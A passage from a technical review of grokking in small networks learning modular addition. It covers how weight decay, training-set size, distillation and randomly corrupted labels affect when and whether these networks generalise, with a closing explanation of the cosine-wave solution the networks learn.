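Weight decay reduces the amount of data a network needs within a fixed training budget, but it may not change which solution the network ends up with. Varma and colleagues predicted that the critical size would be the same at any strength of weight decay above zero. In the invented example above, doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the two penalties are still equal at 1,000 examples. The ungrokking experiments matched this prediction, with almost the same curves of test accuracy against training-set size for different strengths of weight decay. But those networks had already learned the rule, so the experiments don't show whether weight decay helps a network find it.

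In Power and colleagues' experiments, adding weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise within the training budget. The power law relating generalisation time to data and weight decay implies that doubling weight decay could let a network generalise in the same time with roughly 20% fewer examples. The formula is unreliable near the critical dataset size, but it shows how faster learning can look like a lower threshold.

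Mohamadi and colleagues' theory connects weight size to data more directly. With n training examples, a largest weight r, a margin γ and a hidden layer of width h, their limit on the error is proportional to

r × √(p/n) × (h²/γ)^(1/3).

If r halves while the margin and width stay the same, n can fall to a quarter for the same guarantee. Shrinking every weight equally does not help, because halving all the weights in this network cuts the margin to an eighth. Less data is needed only if a solution achieves the same margin with smaller weights, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. Mohamadi and colleagues also cite a proof that AdamW, when it uses the whole training set at each step, can only converge to solutions whose largest weight is at most 1/λ, where λ is now the strength of weight decay. Stronger weight decay lowers this limit.

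Too much weight decay can stop a network from fitting its training examples. Liu and colleagues trained their simplified network on 45 of the 55 sums, about twice the number at which the line becomes likely, and varied the decoder's weight decay and learning rate. Depending on these settings, the network generalised promptly, generalised late, only memorised, or failed to fit the training set within 100,000 steps. When the decoder's learning rate was high, little weight decay led to memorisation, and a lot prevented the network from fitting its examples. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, moderate weight decay made generalisation much faster.

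### Learning from a network that has already grokked

A network can generalise from less data with help from another network that has already learned a similar task. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) used knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output probabilities as well as the correct labels. The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113 using 35% of the table. The student learned the same operation modulo 107. They matched the outputs at the position of the operation symbol instead of at the modulus, so that the student would learn about the operation in general.

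| Share of the student's table in training | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Grokked with weight decay, but not without it in 15,000 steps | Generalised sooner, with or without weight decay |
| 25% | Did not grok | Generalised |
| 20% | Did not grok in 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay | Generalised, with or without weight decay |

At 20%, students with weight decay generalised better than those without it. Singh and colleagues also took a network that had grokked the task modulo 113 and continued training it on the task modulo 107. It learned the new task quickly but forgot the old one. When they used distillation, the network kept the old task and performed well on the new one with as little as 10% of the new table, or about 1,145 equations. This is fairly close to the 800 to 1,000 sums at which Varma and colleagues' networks kept partial accuracy, although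 the experiments differ in many ways.

Other networks have generalised on 20% of the data or less without a teacher, so the 20% result does not establish a general threshold. Golwala's network generalised on 20% of a similar table after 15,800 steps, Zhu and colleagues' on 16%, and one of Varma and colleagues' on 12% after millions of epochs. Singh and colleagues' students therefore had too little data to generalise with one particular training setup within 30,000 steps.

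The student also had information beyond its own labels, because its teacher had trained on about 4,470 equations, almost twice the 2,290 in 20% of the student's table. The two tasks also overlap, because addition modulo 113 and modulo 107 give the same answer whenever a + b is less than 107, which is true for about half of the student's table. If the teacher's training set was a random 35%, it included about 35% of these shared equations, and many of them would have been in the student's test set. The experiment shows that knowledge from a related task can make up for missing examples, but not that 20% of the table was enough by itself.

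Singh and colleagues argue that their results also contradict the efficiency explanation, because the students generalised without weight decay, even though their weights grew throughout training. This shows that generalisation does not require shrinking weights. It is weaker evidence against efficiency, which concerns how high a score a circuit produces for a given amount of weight. Without weight decay, the weights can keep growing whichever circuit the network uses. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain training without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits.

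If the examples don't determine the rule and the network has no other source for it, no training method can recover it. For modular addition, the amount of data needed to determine the rule appears to be far below the amounts at which networks usually fail. Between these levels, the outcome depends on the starting weights, the training method and the amount of training, so 20% of the addition table can be too little in one experiment and enough in another.

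## How many wrong labels can a network be given and still generalise?

Some networks generalise almost perfectly when a third of their training labels are wrong, while others fail when only a tenth are. The limit depends on the amount of training data, the loss function, the weight decay, and the network's size and type. In nearly all the published experiments, the wrong labels are random, which makes them much easier to overcome than consistent errors.

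### How researchers corrupt labels

Researchers usually pick a share ξ of the training examples at random and replace their answers, but they choose the replacements differently. Power and colleagues gave each selected equation the answer to some other equation in the training set. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, drew each replacement from all the possible answers with equal probability, so a replacement can match the true answer by chance. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the expected share of labels that change as ξ − ξ/K, where K is the number of possible answers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, avoided such matches by drawing only from the wrong answers.

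For the usual primes, the share of labels replaced is almost the same as the share that end up wrong. When p = 97, replacing 35% of the labels makes 34.6% of all labels wrong. In a table with five possible answers, the same procedure would make 28% wrong. Values of ξ are therefore comparable between studies of modular arithmetic, but not always between tasks.

None of these methods gives the network a second rule to learn, because the wrong labels are random. If every wrong label were instead one too high, the rule a + b + 1 would fit them all, and a network could learn it as easily as a + b.

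### Adding up to 3,000 outliers

In their supplementary experiment, Power and colleagues replaced the answers to k equations in the training set, with k set to 0, 10, 100, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000. For each k, they varied the data fraction and recorded how well the network generalised. Up to 1,000 of these outliers had little effect. With 2,000 or 3,000, the network generalised over a narrower range of data fractions.

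Power and colleagues had considered two possible outcomes. The network might learn the rule and give the true answer even for the outliers, which would lower its training accuracy. Or it might fit every outlier and fail to generalise, because a rule with k exceptions is much more complicated than the rule alone. The first never happened, because every run reached 100% training accuracy, and the number of outliers hardly affected how long this took. The second happened only when there were many outliers or few training examples. In the other runs, the network memorised the outliers and still learned the rule. They took this as further evidence that their network could store far more than the training set required, and so that there was a need to explain why it generalised at all.

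Their description does not name the operation, so we can only estimate what share of the training set k outliers make up. If half the table is used for training, 1,000 outliers would be about 21% of the training set for an operation modulo 97 and 14% for the permutation task S5. For 3,000 outliers, the shares would be about 64% and 42%.

Fixing k also mixes the effects of noise and scarcity. On S5, 3,000 outliers make up 26% of a training set that covers 80% of the table, but 69% of one that covers 30%. The networks with the least data therefore had the highest share of wrong labels. This would narrow the range of data fractions at which networks generalise, even if a given share of wrong labels did the same harm at every training set size.

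### Six possible outcomes

Doshi and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 97, separately varying the fraction of the data used for training and the fraction of training labels that were corrupted. They used 17 values from 0.1 to 0.9 for the first and 19 values from 0 to 0.9 for the second, giving 323 combinations for each training method. The network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and each neuron squared its total input. The loss was the squared difference between the network's outputs and the target, which was 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for every other answer. Each training step used the whole training set, and training stopped after 2,000 steps.

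They sorted the results into six phases by final accuracy. The last column works out the thresholds for ξ = 0.35.

| Phase | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | At ξ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | below 90% but at least 100(1.05 − ξ)% | 70% to 90% |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 100(1.05 − ξ)% | below 70% |
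| Memorisation | below 90% | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Forgetting | below 90%, after generalising earlier | below 90% | below 90% |
| Confusion | below 90% throughout | below 90% | below 90% |

"Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, the reverse of the usual order. In full inversion, the network follows the rule on every example, including the mislabelled ones, so its training accuracy is close to 100(1 − ξ)%. Doshi and colleagues used 1.05 instead of 1 in the threshold to allow for lucky guesses and random variation.

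The phases are informative mainly at higher levels of label noise. At ξ = 0.1, a training accuracy of 92% meets the conditions for both coexistence and full inversion, and at ξ = 0.15 or below, no result can count as partial inversion.

Weight decay changes the outcome, for example, when half the table is used for training and ξ = 0.35. The training set then holds about 4,700 equations, about 1,650 of them with replaced answers.

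- **Weight decay 0:** coexistence. The network fits nearly all the labels, right and wrong, and answers nearly all the test equations correctly.
- **Weight decay 5:** partial inversion. Test accuracy stays near 100%, but the network fits only some of the wrong labels and gives the true answer for the rest.
- **Weight decay 15:** full inversion. Test accuracy is still near 100%, while training accuracy levels off near 65%.
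- **Weight decay 20:** forgetting. The network first reaches the same state as at 15, but then both accuracies fall to the level of guessing.

For a corrupted training example, the network gives its highest output scores to the supplied label and the true answer. Without weight decay, the supplied label scores higher. At a weight decay of 5, the two scores are similar, so either can be higher. At 15, the true answer scores far higher. The network has therefore learned the rule in all three cases, and weight decay determines how strongly the memorised exceptions override it.

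Forgetting has a different cause. The weights keep shrinking until they are almost zero. Doshi and colleagues offer the rough explanation that, near the rule-following solution, the updates from the training examples weaken faster than the weights do, so they cannot counteract the decay. They saw forgetting only in networks that had already grokked, and only with training algorithms that adapt the step size for each weight, such as AdamW.

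Across the whole diagram, networks with more data tolerated more corruption. When data were scarce or corruption was very high, the networks memorised every label and did no better than guessing on the test set. Increasing weight decay from zero let networks generalise from smaller training sets and with more wrong labels. With plenty of data, some networks gave the true answers for some of the corrupted examples even without weight decay.

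As with smaller training sets, part of this gain may come from faster generalisation. Wrong labels can delay generalisation, so some of the runs in the memorisation phase might have generalised with more than 2,000 steps.

Dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, also produced inversion in this network. Very high dropout led to confusion instead, because the few neurons left on at any time could not store the wrong labels. Doshi and colleagues found dropout mostly unhelpful in one-layer transformers and in networks with two hidden layers, where only weight decay led to full inversion. In the original network, modular multiplication gave almost the same phase diagram as addition.

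### Why random errors do little damage

A network may be able to learn the right rule when a third of its examples contradict it because, among equations with the same true answer, the correct label is still far more common than any wrong one. With p = 97, each answer is correct for 97 of the 9,409 equations, and about 48 of those are in the training set when it covers half the table. At ξ = 0.35, about 31 of the 48 training equations whose true answer is 10 still have that label. The other 17 are scattered over 97 possible labels, so each wrong label appears about 0.2 times on average and rarely more than twice.

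Consistent errors would be far more harmful than random ones. If each replaced answer were one too high, the same 48 equations would include 17 elevens, and the elevens would outnumber the tens once ξ passed 0.5. With random errors, the true answer remains the most common label at much higher values of ξ. Even at ξ = 0.9, about five of the 48 labels would be tens, while each wrong label would appear less than 0.5 times on average.

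The count is only an illustration, because it assumes that someone has already sorted the equations by their true answer. Nothing in the input shows that 3 + 7 and 50 + 57 have the same answer, so the network has to discover the grouping from the same labels, and that grouping is most of what it has to learn. The count therefore measures how much evidence the training set contains, but not whether the network will learn from it.

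Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive a related result for early training, when the weights are still small, without assuming the grouping. Random labels push the weights in directions that cancel out on average, so the average push towards periodic features falls only to 1 − ξ of its original strength, or 65% at ξ = 0.35.

The cancellation is not exact in any one training set. Wang and colleagues show that the variance of the leftover error is at most proportional to

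(1 − α + ξ) / (αp³).

When half the table is used for training, raising ξ from 0 to 0.35 increases this limit by 70%. Wrong labels therefore weaken the useful signal and add random variation to it, but they do not lead the network towards a different answer. The result does not cover the later stages of training, when the weights are larger and the network memorises individual exceptions.

### When the labels favour the rule but the network fails

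The number of wrong labels alone is a poor guide to whether a network will generalise, because some networks tolerate far fewer than others. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained much less tolerant networks on 30% of the sums modulo 97. Each had one hidden layer of 256 neurons using the ReLU function, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Averaged over 15 seeds, test accuracy was 99.98% with correct labels, 92.7% with 5% of them wrong, 55% with 10%, 21% with 15%, 5% with 20% and 0.4% with 30%. The last figure is lower than guessing would give.

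A short training budget is unlikely to be the reason. Swaroop stopped a run only after 50,000 steps without improvement in accuracy on unseen sums, or after 500,000 steps in total, whereas Doshi and colleagues trained their networks for only 2,000 steps. The weights contained much of the structure needed for the rule, but the networks' answers did not reflect it.

In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the effect of the same wrong labels can depend on weight decay. They trained a network with 2,000 hidden neurons and GELU activations (a smooth variant of ReLU) on 80% of the sums modulo 113, with 10% of the training labels replaced. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the labels and scored 0% on the test set. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it generalised while fitting nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. At 0.0005, it generalised without fitting the wrong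 labels, and at 0.001, it learned nothing.

The table compares the label counts in these experiments with the test accuracy the networks reached. The counts are averages for equations that share one true answer.

| Experiment | Training examples per answer | With the true label | Copies of each wrong label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues, ξ = 0.35, no weight decay | 48 | 31 | 0.2 | near 100% |
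| Swaroop, ξ = 0.05 | 29 | 28 | 0.02 | 92.7% |
| Swaroop, ξ = 0.10 | 29 | 26 | 0.03 | 55% |
| Swaroop, ξ = 0.30 | 29 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, ξ = 0.10 | 90 | 81 | 0.08 | 0% to nearly 100%, depending on weight decay |

In every row, the true label is more than a hundred times as common as any single wrong label. Swaroop's networks had a smaller share of wrong labels (ξ = 0.10) than Doshi and colleagues' network (ξ = 0.35), but did far worse.

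The loss function probably explains part of the gap. Swaroop used cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing between answers, which depends on the probability the network gives the labelled answer. When the network is confident in the true answer and the label is wrong, this loss can grow without limit, so each wrong label strongly affects the weights. Under squared error, an output that exactly matches the true answer has a fixed, modest penalty for a wrong label. When Doshi and colleagues switched their network to cross-entropy, it tolerated less corruption and needed much stronger regularisation. Inversion then appeared only within a narrow band of weight decay, beyond which the network fell into confusion.

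The activation function matters too. When Doshi and colleagues replaced squaring with ReLU, the network again needed more regularisation to grok. Swaroop's setup combined cross-entropy, ReLU and a smaller training set, each of which could be expected to lower tolerance of wrong labels. No experiment has changed them one at a time between the two setups, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the difference.

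Swaroop also used only one weight decay value, 1, which is not directly comparable with Doshi and colleagues' values. In the usual version of AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. This is 0.1% per step in Swaroop's runs and 5% in Doshi and colleagues' runs with a weight decay of 5. Stronger decay might have helped Swaroop's networks ignore the wrong labels, but the difference in decay cannot fully explain the different results, because Doshi and colleagues' network generalised at ξ = 0.35 with no weight decay.

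### Larger networks and wrong labels

A larger network often generalises better than a medium-sized one, even though it has more room to memorise wrong labels. Liu and Lu trained networks of nine different hidden-layer widths, from 17 to 4,097 neurons, for 200,000 epochs with cross-entropy loss. The training set was half of the sums modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. As width increased, test error rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training labels, including the wrong ones. Beyond that size, test error fell again, a pattern called double descent.

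Networks below the threshold cannot store all the wrong labels, so they often give the true answer even for mislabelled examples. Near the threshold, a network can fit the wrong labels only by using almost all its capacity, which leaves little for the rule. A much larger network has enough capacity for both. Liu and Lu found the same pattern when they trained on 40%, 50% and 60% of the table, with three training algorithms, and in subtraction and multiplication as well as addition. By default they used a single random seed, so the general shape is better established than the exact position of any peak.

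Increasing the weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks. Weight decay limits how large the weights can grow, so a network needs more neurons to fit the same wrong labels. With weak decay, a network can therefore be above the threshold, where it fits the wrong labels and generalises, while a network of the same width with strong decay is below it and ignores them. Doshi and colleagues found these two phases, coexistence and inversion, by changing weight decay at one width. A moderate increase in either size or weight decay could make generalisation worse by bringing the network closer to the threshold between these phases.

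Test loss also fell in networks above the threshold, even when accuracy was already high. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a small network that follows the rule but cannot memorise the exceptions minimises its training loss by giving the true answer a probability of about 70%. It does the same on the test equations, which raises its test loss even though it answers them all correctly. A larger network can memorise the exceptions separately and give the true answer a probability close to 100% everywhere else.

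How much extra width helps depends on the activation function. As Liu and Lu enlarged their networks, test accuracy kept improving or held steady with ReLU but reached a ceiling with squaring or GELU. They suggest that the symmetry of squaring and GELU restricts how a network can store exceptions without disturbing the rule. Similarly, when Doshi and colleagues went from 500 to 5,000 neurons, their ReLU network improved greatly but their squaring network got slightly worse. The ceiling for GELU is not universal, though, since Wang and colleagues' GELU network reached almost 100% with more data and only 10% noise.

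Network size may also help explain Swaroop's results. Swaroop varied the number of neurons only in runs with correct labels and used 256 neurons in every run with wrong labels. If that width was close to the interpolation threshold, a much wider ReLU network might have tolerated more noise. Testing several widths at ξ = 0.10 would show whether wider networks do.

Double descent can also happen while a single network trains, when its test error falls, rises and falls again. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tested this with 0%, 10% and 20% of labels wrong, and did not find the pattern at 0%. But wrong labels are not always necessary. In the 2022 division run, validation loss rose and then fell with every label correct, although accuracy did not dip in the same way.

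Some networks cannot fit every wrong label, whatever their size. Liu and Lu built a network that treats the two numbers in a sum identically, so it gives the same answer to 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. If both are in the training set with different labels, the network cannot fit both. If only 3 + 8 is in the training set and its label is wrong, memorising that label also makes the network wrong on 8 + 3 in the test set. With half the table in training and ξ = 0.3, about 15% of test equations have a swapped version in the training set with a wrong label.

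In these networks, test accuracy changed irregularly with width. It improved steadily with width when Liu and Lu gave a + b and b + a the same wrong answer in each corrupted sum, because a wide enough network could then fit all the labels. With the original random errors, stronger weight decay helped more than extra neurons, since it led the network to fit the rule instead of the wrong labels.

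## When does generalisation arrive if some labels are wrong?

Wrong labels delay generalisation, and the delay usually grows with their share of the training set. In one set of experiments, networks with 10% of their labels wrong took from about two to at least nine times as long to generalise as networks with correct labels, depending on the training settings. In some runs with wrong labels, the network generalises first and later stops fitting the wrong labels it had memorised.

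### The first few hundred steps

At the very start of training, networks fit the wrong labels faster than the true ones. Liu and Lu found this in addition modulo 113 by measuring training accuracy separately for the two groups, using the whole training set at every training step. The difference in speed was modest, but it appeared in small and large networks and with four training algorithms. It was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

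Liu and Lu's explanation starts from the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the total loss. Let G₁ be the summed gradient from the N₁ examples with true labels, and G₂ the summed gradient from the N₂ examples with wrong ones. A small step then lowers the loss per example at rates proportional to

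- G₁ · (G₁ + G₂) / N₁ for true labels
- G₂ · (G₁ + G₂) / N₂ for wrong labels.

The dot product is positive when two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. At the start of training, G₁ · G₂ was negative, so the two groups' gradients partly conflicted. Both rates were still positive, and the rate for wrong labels was higher. Liu and Lu attribute this to the small number of wrong labels, since a gain shared among fewer examples is larger for each one. But the harm from the conflict is also shared among fewer examples. Wrong labels can have the higher rate only if their gradients cancel one another less, per example, than those of true labels.

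Wang and colleagues offer a reason why wrong labels might affect when generalisation arrives. They use "probability signatures", which record how often each label occurs with each number in the training set. In a correct addition table, each answer appears exactly once among the sums that start with 3. Early in training, these sums pull the weights for 3 towards different answers, and the pulls partly cancel out. A wrong label can break this pattern. If 3 + 20 is labelled 10, it has the same label as 3 + 7, so learning to associate 3 with 10 lowers the loss on both.

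Wang and colleagues calculate that, for a complete table, an example with a wrong label has about two such partners on average, while one with a true label has about 2ξ, or 0.2 when ξ = 0.1. The difference is larger when fewer labels are wrong, as in Liu and Lu's results.

Two experiments support this account. In the first, Wang and colleagues took the wrong labels from a second table in which every answer also appears once in each row and column. As their count predicts for this setup, the loss fell first on the smaller group, which was the wrong labels when ξ was below 0.5 and the true labels when it was above. In the second, they mixed multiplication modulo 59, 60 and 61, with no wrong labels. Because 60 is not prime, answers repeat within its rows, and the loss on those examples fell much faster. The early advantage therefore comes from repeated pairings of numbers and labels, which random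 errors create by chance.

According to an older view, networks fit typical examples first and atypical ones later, so stopping training early prevents them from fitting wrong labels. Liu and Lu cite a 2020 paper by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak as an example. Image classification differs from learning addition in at least two ways. Images of the same object tend to look alike, so fitting one correct label helps with others, whereas 3 + 7 and 4 + 6 have nothing in common until the network has learned something about addition. Image networks also usually train on small batches. Liu and Lu expect the early advantage of wrong labels to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different errors and so pushes the network less steadily towards any one of them.

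They also report the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but their numbers do not show it. With 5% of labels wrong, a network trained on the full set at each step scored 10.87% on the wrong labels and 2.86% on the true ones after one epoch. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, a network that gave the true digit 2.86% of the time and had learned nothing about the errors would match (100 − 2.86)/9 = 10.8% of them by chance. After the second epoch, the scores were 6.47% and 46.29%, and the same calculation gives 6.0% for the wrong labels. The results with 20% of labels wrong fit this calculation equally well. The network had therefore learned many true labels before it showed any sign of fitting the wrong ones, as the older view predicts.

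In modular addition, the network has usually memorised the wrong labels long before it learns the rule, so stopping training early would be a poor defence against them.

### How much longer is the wait?

Liu and Lu's networks still grokked when some labels were wrong, and they generalised sooner when fewer labels were wrong, whether trained with Adam, AdamW or Muon. Stronger weight decay also made them generalise sooner with AdamW and Muon, but not clearly with Adam.

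Singavarapu (2025), in *Investigating the impact of low to moderate level label noise*, measured the delay before generalisation in more detail by training 155 networks on 40% of the sums modulo 97. The share of wrong labels ranged from 0% to 15% in steps of 0.5%, with five runs at each level. The networks had three hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons each and were trained with AdamW for up to 50,000 epochs. Singavarapu counted a run as grokking if training accuracy reached 95% and test accuracy later came within five percentage points of training accuracy.

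The average time to generalise rose from 588 epochs with correct labels to 12,509 epochs with 15% of them wrong. Most of the increase came after the networks had memorised the training data. In example runs with 0%, 5% and 10% of labels wrong, training accuracy reached 95% at epochs 334, 363 and 412.

Singavarapu concludes that the time to generalisation grows exponentially and fits it with the formula 411.6 × e^(0.235n), where n is the percentage of wrong labels. Under this formula, the time increases by about 26% for each extra percentage point. The table compares the formula with the measured averages.

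| Wrong labels | Measured time (epochs) | Time from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 588 | 412 |
| 5% | 949 | 1,333 |
| 8% | 1,686 | 2,697 |
| 10% | 5,095 | 4,316 |
| 15% | 12,509 | 13,975 |

The formula accounts for about 86% of the variation (R² = 0.855), but most of that variation is at the high end. A slow rise followed by a steep one describes the data better than a single exponential. The time to generalise rises by about 10% per percentage point of noise up to 5% noise, 40% per point from there to 10%, and 20% per point after that. Between 8% and 9.5% noise, it more than triples.

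With only five runs per level, small differences are also uncertain. Singavarapu says that even 0.5% wrong labels measurably slow grokking, but the averages were 617 and 588 epochs, with standard deviations of about 50, so the difference could easily be chance. Singavarapu also says in the discussion that 5% noise makes generalisation take nearly six times as long, but the measured increase is 1.6 times.

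The learning rate fell to just over half its peak by epoch 12,500, so the slowest runs trained at a lower rate by the end. If progress is proportional to the learning rate, this accounts for about a quarter of the time to generalise at 15% noise, far too little to explain a twentyfold rise.

### Runs that reach the limit

Singavarapu reports that all 155 networks generalised, so missing runs should not distort the main averages. But when the experiment was repeated with the same settings, five new runs at 15% noise averaged 25,455 epochs, twice the original figure, with a standard deviation of 20,051. Two runs that hit the limit of 50,000 epochs and three that generalised around epoch 9,100 would produce almost exactly those numbers.

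Singavarapu does record the epoch limit as the generalisation time in other cases. Some settings have an average of exactly 50,000 epochs and a standard deviation of zero, which means none of their five runs had generalised by the end. Recording the limit for runs that didn't generalise makes the averages too low, as would leaving those runs out. The next table shows the repeat alongside four other settings and marks these cases as failures.

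| Weight decay | Learning rate | 0% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 594 | 839 | 4,561 | 25,455 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 1,249 | 1,700 | 2,982 | 19,349 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 359 | 433 | 643 | none in 50,000 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 5,093 | 8,804 | none in 50,000 | none in 50,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 389 | 504 | 715 | 14,681 |

The effect of 10% label noise depends heavily on the training settings. It less than doubled the generalisation time with a weight decay of 2, but no network generalised before the limit with a learning rate of 0.001. Stronger weight decay and higher learning rates helped with up to 10% noise but helped little at 15%.

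Singavarapu fitted exponentials only to the first two rows and treated the other three as boundary cases. The growth rate in the first row comes from the main experiment, so it is not a second measurement.

Singavarapu suggests that the growth is exponential because training with k wrong labels requires searching through 2ᵏ possible sets of errors. Each additional percentage point of noise makes about 38 more labels wrong, which would multiply the search by 2³⁸, or about 270 billion, but the fitted time rises by only 26%.

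The study appeared in the *Journal of High School Science*, which publishes research by high-school students. It describes label noise in grokking as unexplored, although Power and colleagues tested it in 2022 and Doshi and colleagues studied it at length in 2023. Its tables are nevertheless unusually detailed, and Liu and Lu's results support the general finding that wrong labels delay generalisation. The exponential law needs independent replication, preferably with more runs per noise level, a constant learning rate and a separate count of runs that reach the limit.

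A shorter training budget can make the same delay look like a failure to generalise. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on 30% of a modular addition table. They shuffled the labels within a chosen share of the training examples, so each answer still appeared as often as before. With up to 10% of labels shuffled, the transformers consistently grokked. With 20% or more, they fitted the training set but did not generalise within 60,000 steps. Tang and colleagues report no results between 10% and 20%, so these experiments do not show how sharp the change is.

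With correct labels and p = 197, the same kind of transformer, trained on 30% of the table, generalised after about 15,000 to 20,000 steps. If the networks in the shuffling test would have taken a similar time with correct labels, any run delayed more than three- or fourfold would have missed the 60,000-step deadline. Singavarapu's networks took about 15 steps per epoch, so 60,000 steps would be about 4,000 epochs. In the main experiment, the average generalisation time was longer than 4,000 epochs at every noise level from 9.5% upwards.

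The transformers with 20% of their labels shuffled might therefore have generalised later. Longer training does not always help, though, as Swaroop's networks failed to generalise with the same share of wrong labels even when allowed to train for much longer.

### Dropping the wrong labels

Doshi and colleagues found that a regularised network trained on noisy labels can keep changing after it generalises. It first groks, reaching high accuracy on both the training and test sets while still giving the wrong labels it has memorised. It then drops those labels and reaches full inversion. Training accuracy falls suddenly from 100% to about 100(1 − ξ)%, where ξ is the fraction of training labels that are wrong, while test accuracy stays high.

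With ξ = 0.35, an idealised run of this kind would look like this:

| Point in training | All training labels | True labels only | Wrong labels only | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After memorisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 1% |
| After generalisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After dropping the wrong labels | 65% | 100% | about 1% | 100% |

Nanda and colleagues' networks also lost their memorised answers, but their training accuracy did not change because the labels were correct and the rule gave the same answers. When some labels are wrong, the rule's answers for those examples don't match the labels, so losing the memorised answers lowers training accuracy.

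Removing them also raises the training loss, so weight decay has to be strong enough to outweigh the pressure to fit every label. Wang and colleagues similarly saw a ReLU network trained with 30% of its labels wrong reach high accuracy on both true and wrong labels, then lose accuracy as weight decay shrank the weights.

### Which measures still work?

A definition of grokking that requires 99% training accuracy can miss networks that have learned the rule perfectly. Once more than about 1% of labels are wrong, a network that follows the rule on every example scores below 99% on its training set. If the network never fits the wrong labels, it has no memorisation time under this definition, so the delay between memorisation and generalisation cannot be measured. If it fits them and later drops them, the first time training accuracy crosses 99% still marks memorisation, but a check at the end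 of training would wrongly suggest that the network had failed to learn.

Singavarapu instead compared test accuracy with training accuracy, but the gap between them can close because training accuracy falls. If 15% of labels are wrong and the network no longer fits any of them, training accuracy settles near 85%, so a test accuracy of 80% is enough to count as generalisation.

Singavarapu's measure of the gap between training and test accuracy starts when training accuracy reaches 95%, so it can also miss what happened earlier. With a weight decay of 2 or a learning rate of 0.01, the measured gap was exactly zero in all five runs at 10% noise. Test accuracy may already have been close to training accuracy when the measure started, or the networks may not have fitted the wrong labels and so never reached 95% training accuracy. The published figures do not show which happened.

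Tracking accuracy separately on the correct and wrong training labels avoids these problems. Memorisation time can be defined as the step when accuracy on the correct training labels first reaches 99%, and generalisation time as the step when accuracy on a correctly labelled test set reaches a fixed level. The delay between them has the same meaning at every noise level. A third curve, for the wrong labels, shows when the network fits them and whether it later stops fitting them.

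Doshi and colleagues separate the groups in this way, as do Liu and Lu. They can do this because they corrupted the labels themselves. In ordinary data, where nobody knows which labels are wrong, a drop in training accuracy could mean that the network is correcting errors or that it is forgetting. Distinguishing the two requires a test set with reliable labels.

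## What do less data and wrong labels change inside the network?

Wrong labels make a network store exceptions alongside the rule, and the rule can still be recovered from the weights even when the network does no better than chance on unseen sums. Removing examples seems mainly to delay the formation of the same internal structure, but there is much less evidence on networks with too little data.

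### How waves can add

Most of the measurements below test for one solution to modular addition. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) writes it out exactly for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron has a weight for every possible first number a, second number b and answer c. Given a and b, the neuron adds their two weights, squares the total, and multiplies the result by its weight for each answer. An answer's score is the sum of these products over all the neurons.

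In Gromov's solution, a neuron's three sets of weights are cosine waves with the same frequency f, which is the number of times the wave repeats as the numbers run from 0 to p − 1:

- cos A for the first number, where A = 2πfa/p + φ₁
- cos B for the second number, where B = 2πfb/p + φ₂
- cos C for the answer, where C = 2πfc/p + φ₃.

The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves sideways. The first two are random, and the third must satisfy φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

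Squaring the total produces a term that depends on a + b:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Multiplying cos(A + B) by the output weight cos C gives ½cos(A + B − C) + ½cos(A + B + C). In A + B − C the phases cancel, because φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, and what remains is

½cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p).

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so this cosine equals 1 at every frequency. If c is wrong, the cosine varies with the frequency, so the contributions of neurons with different frequencies partly cancel. For p = 97, adding one cosine for each of the 48 distinct frequencies gives 48 at the right answer and −0.5 at each of the 96 wrong ones.

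All the other terms keep a random phase that differs from neuron to neuron, so they largely cancel when there are many neurons. By a rough calculation, N neurons give the right answer a useful score of N/2, while the leftover terms typically add up to about √N. That is 250 against 22 with 500 neurons, but only 8 against 4 with 16, which is too close for the network to pick one answer out of 97 reliably. Swaroop built networks with cosine weights by hand, using ReLU neurons instead of squaring ones. Averaged over 40 random seeds, their accuracy was 4% with 16 neurons, 37% with 64, 98% with 256 and 99.99% with 512.

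Training finds nearly the same solution as the formula gives. Gromov trained the squaring network on about half the table and found periodic weights in which φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks can also do better than the formula, because training adjusts the phases so that the leftover terms cancel more completely than they would with random phases.

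### Scoring a neuron

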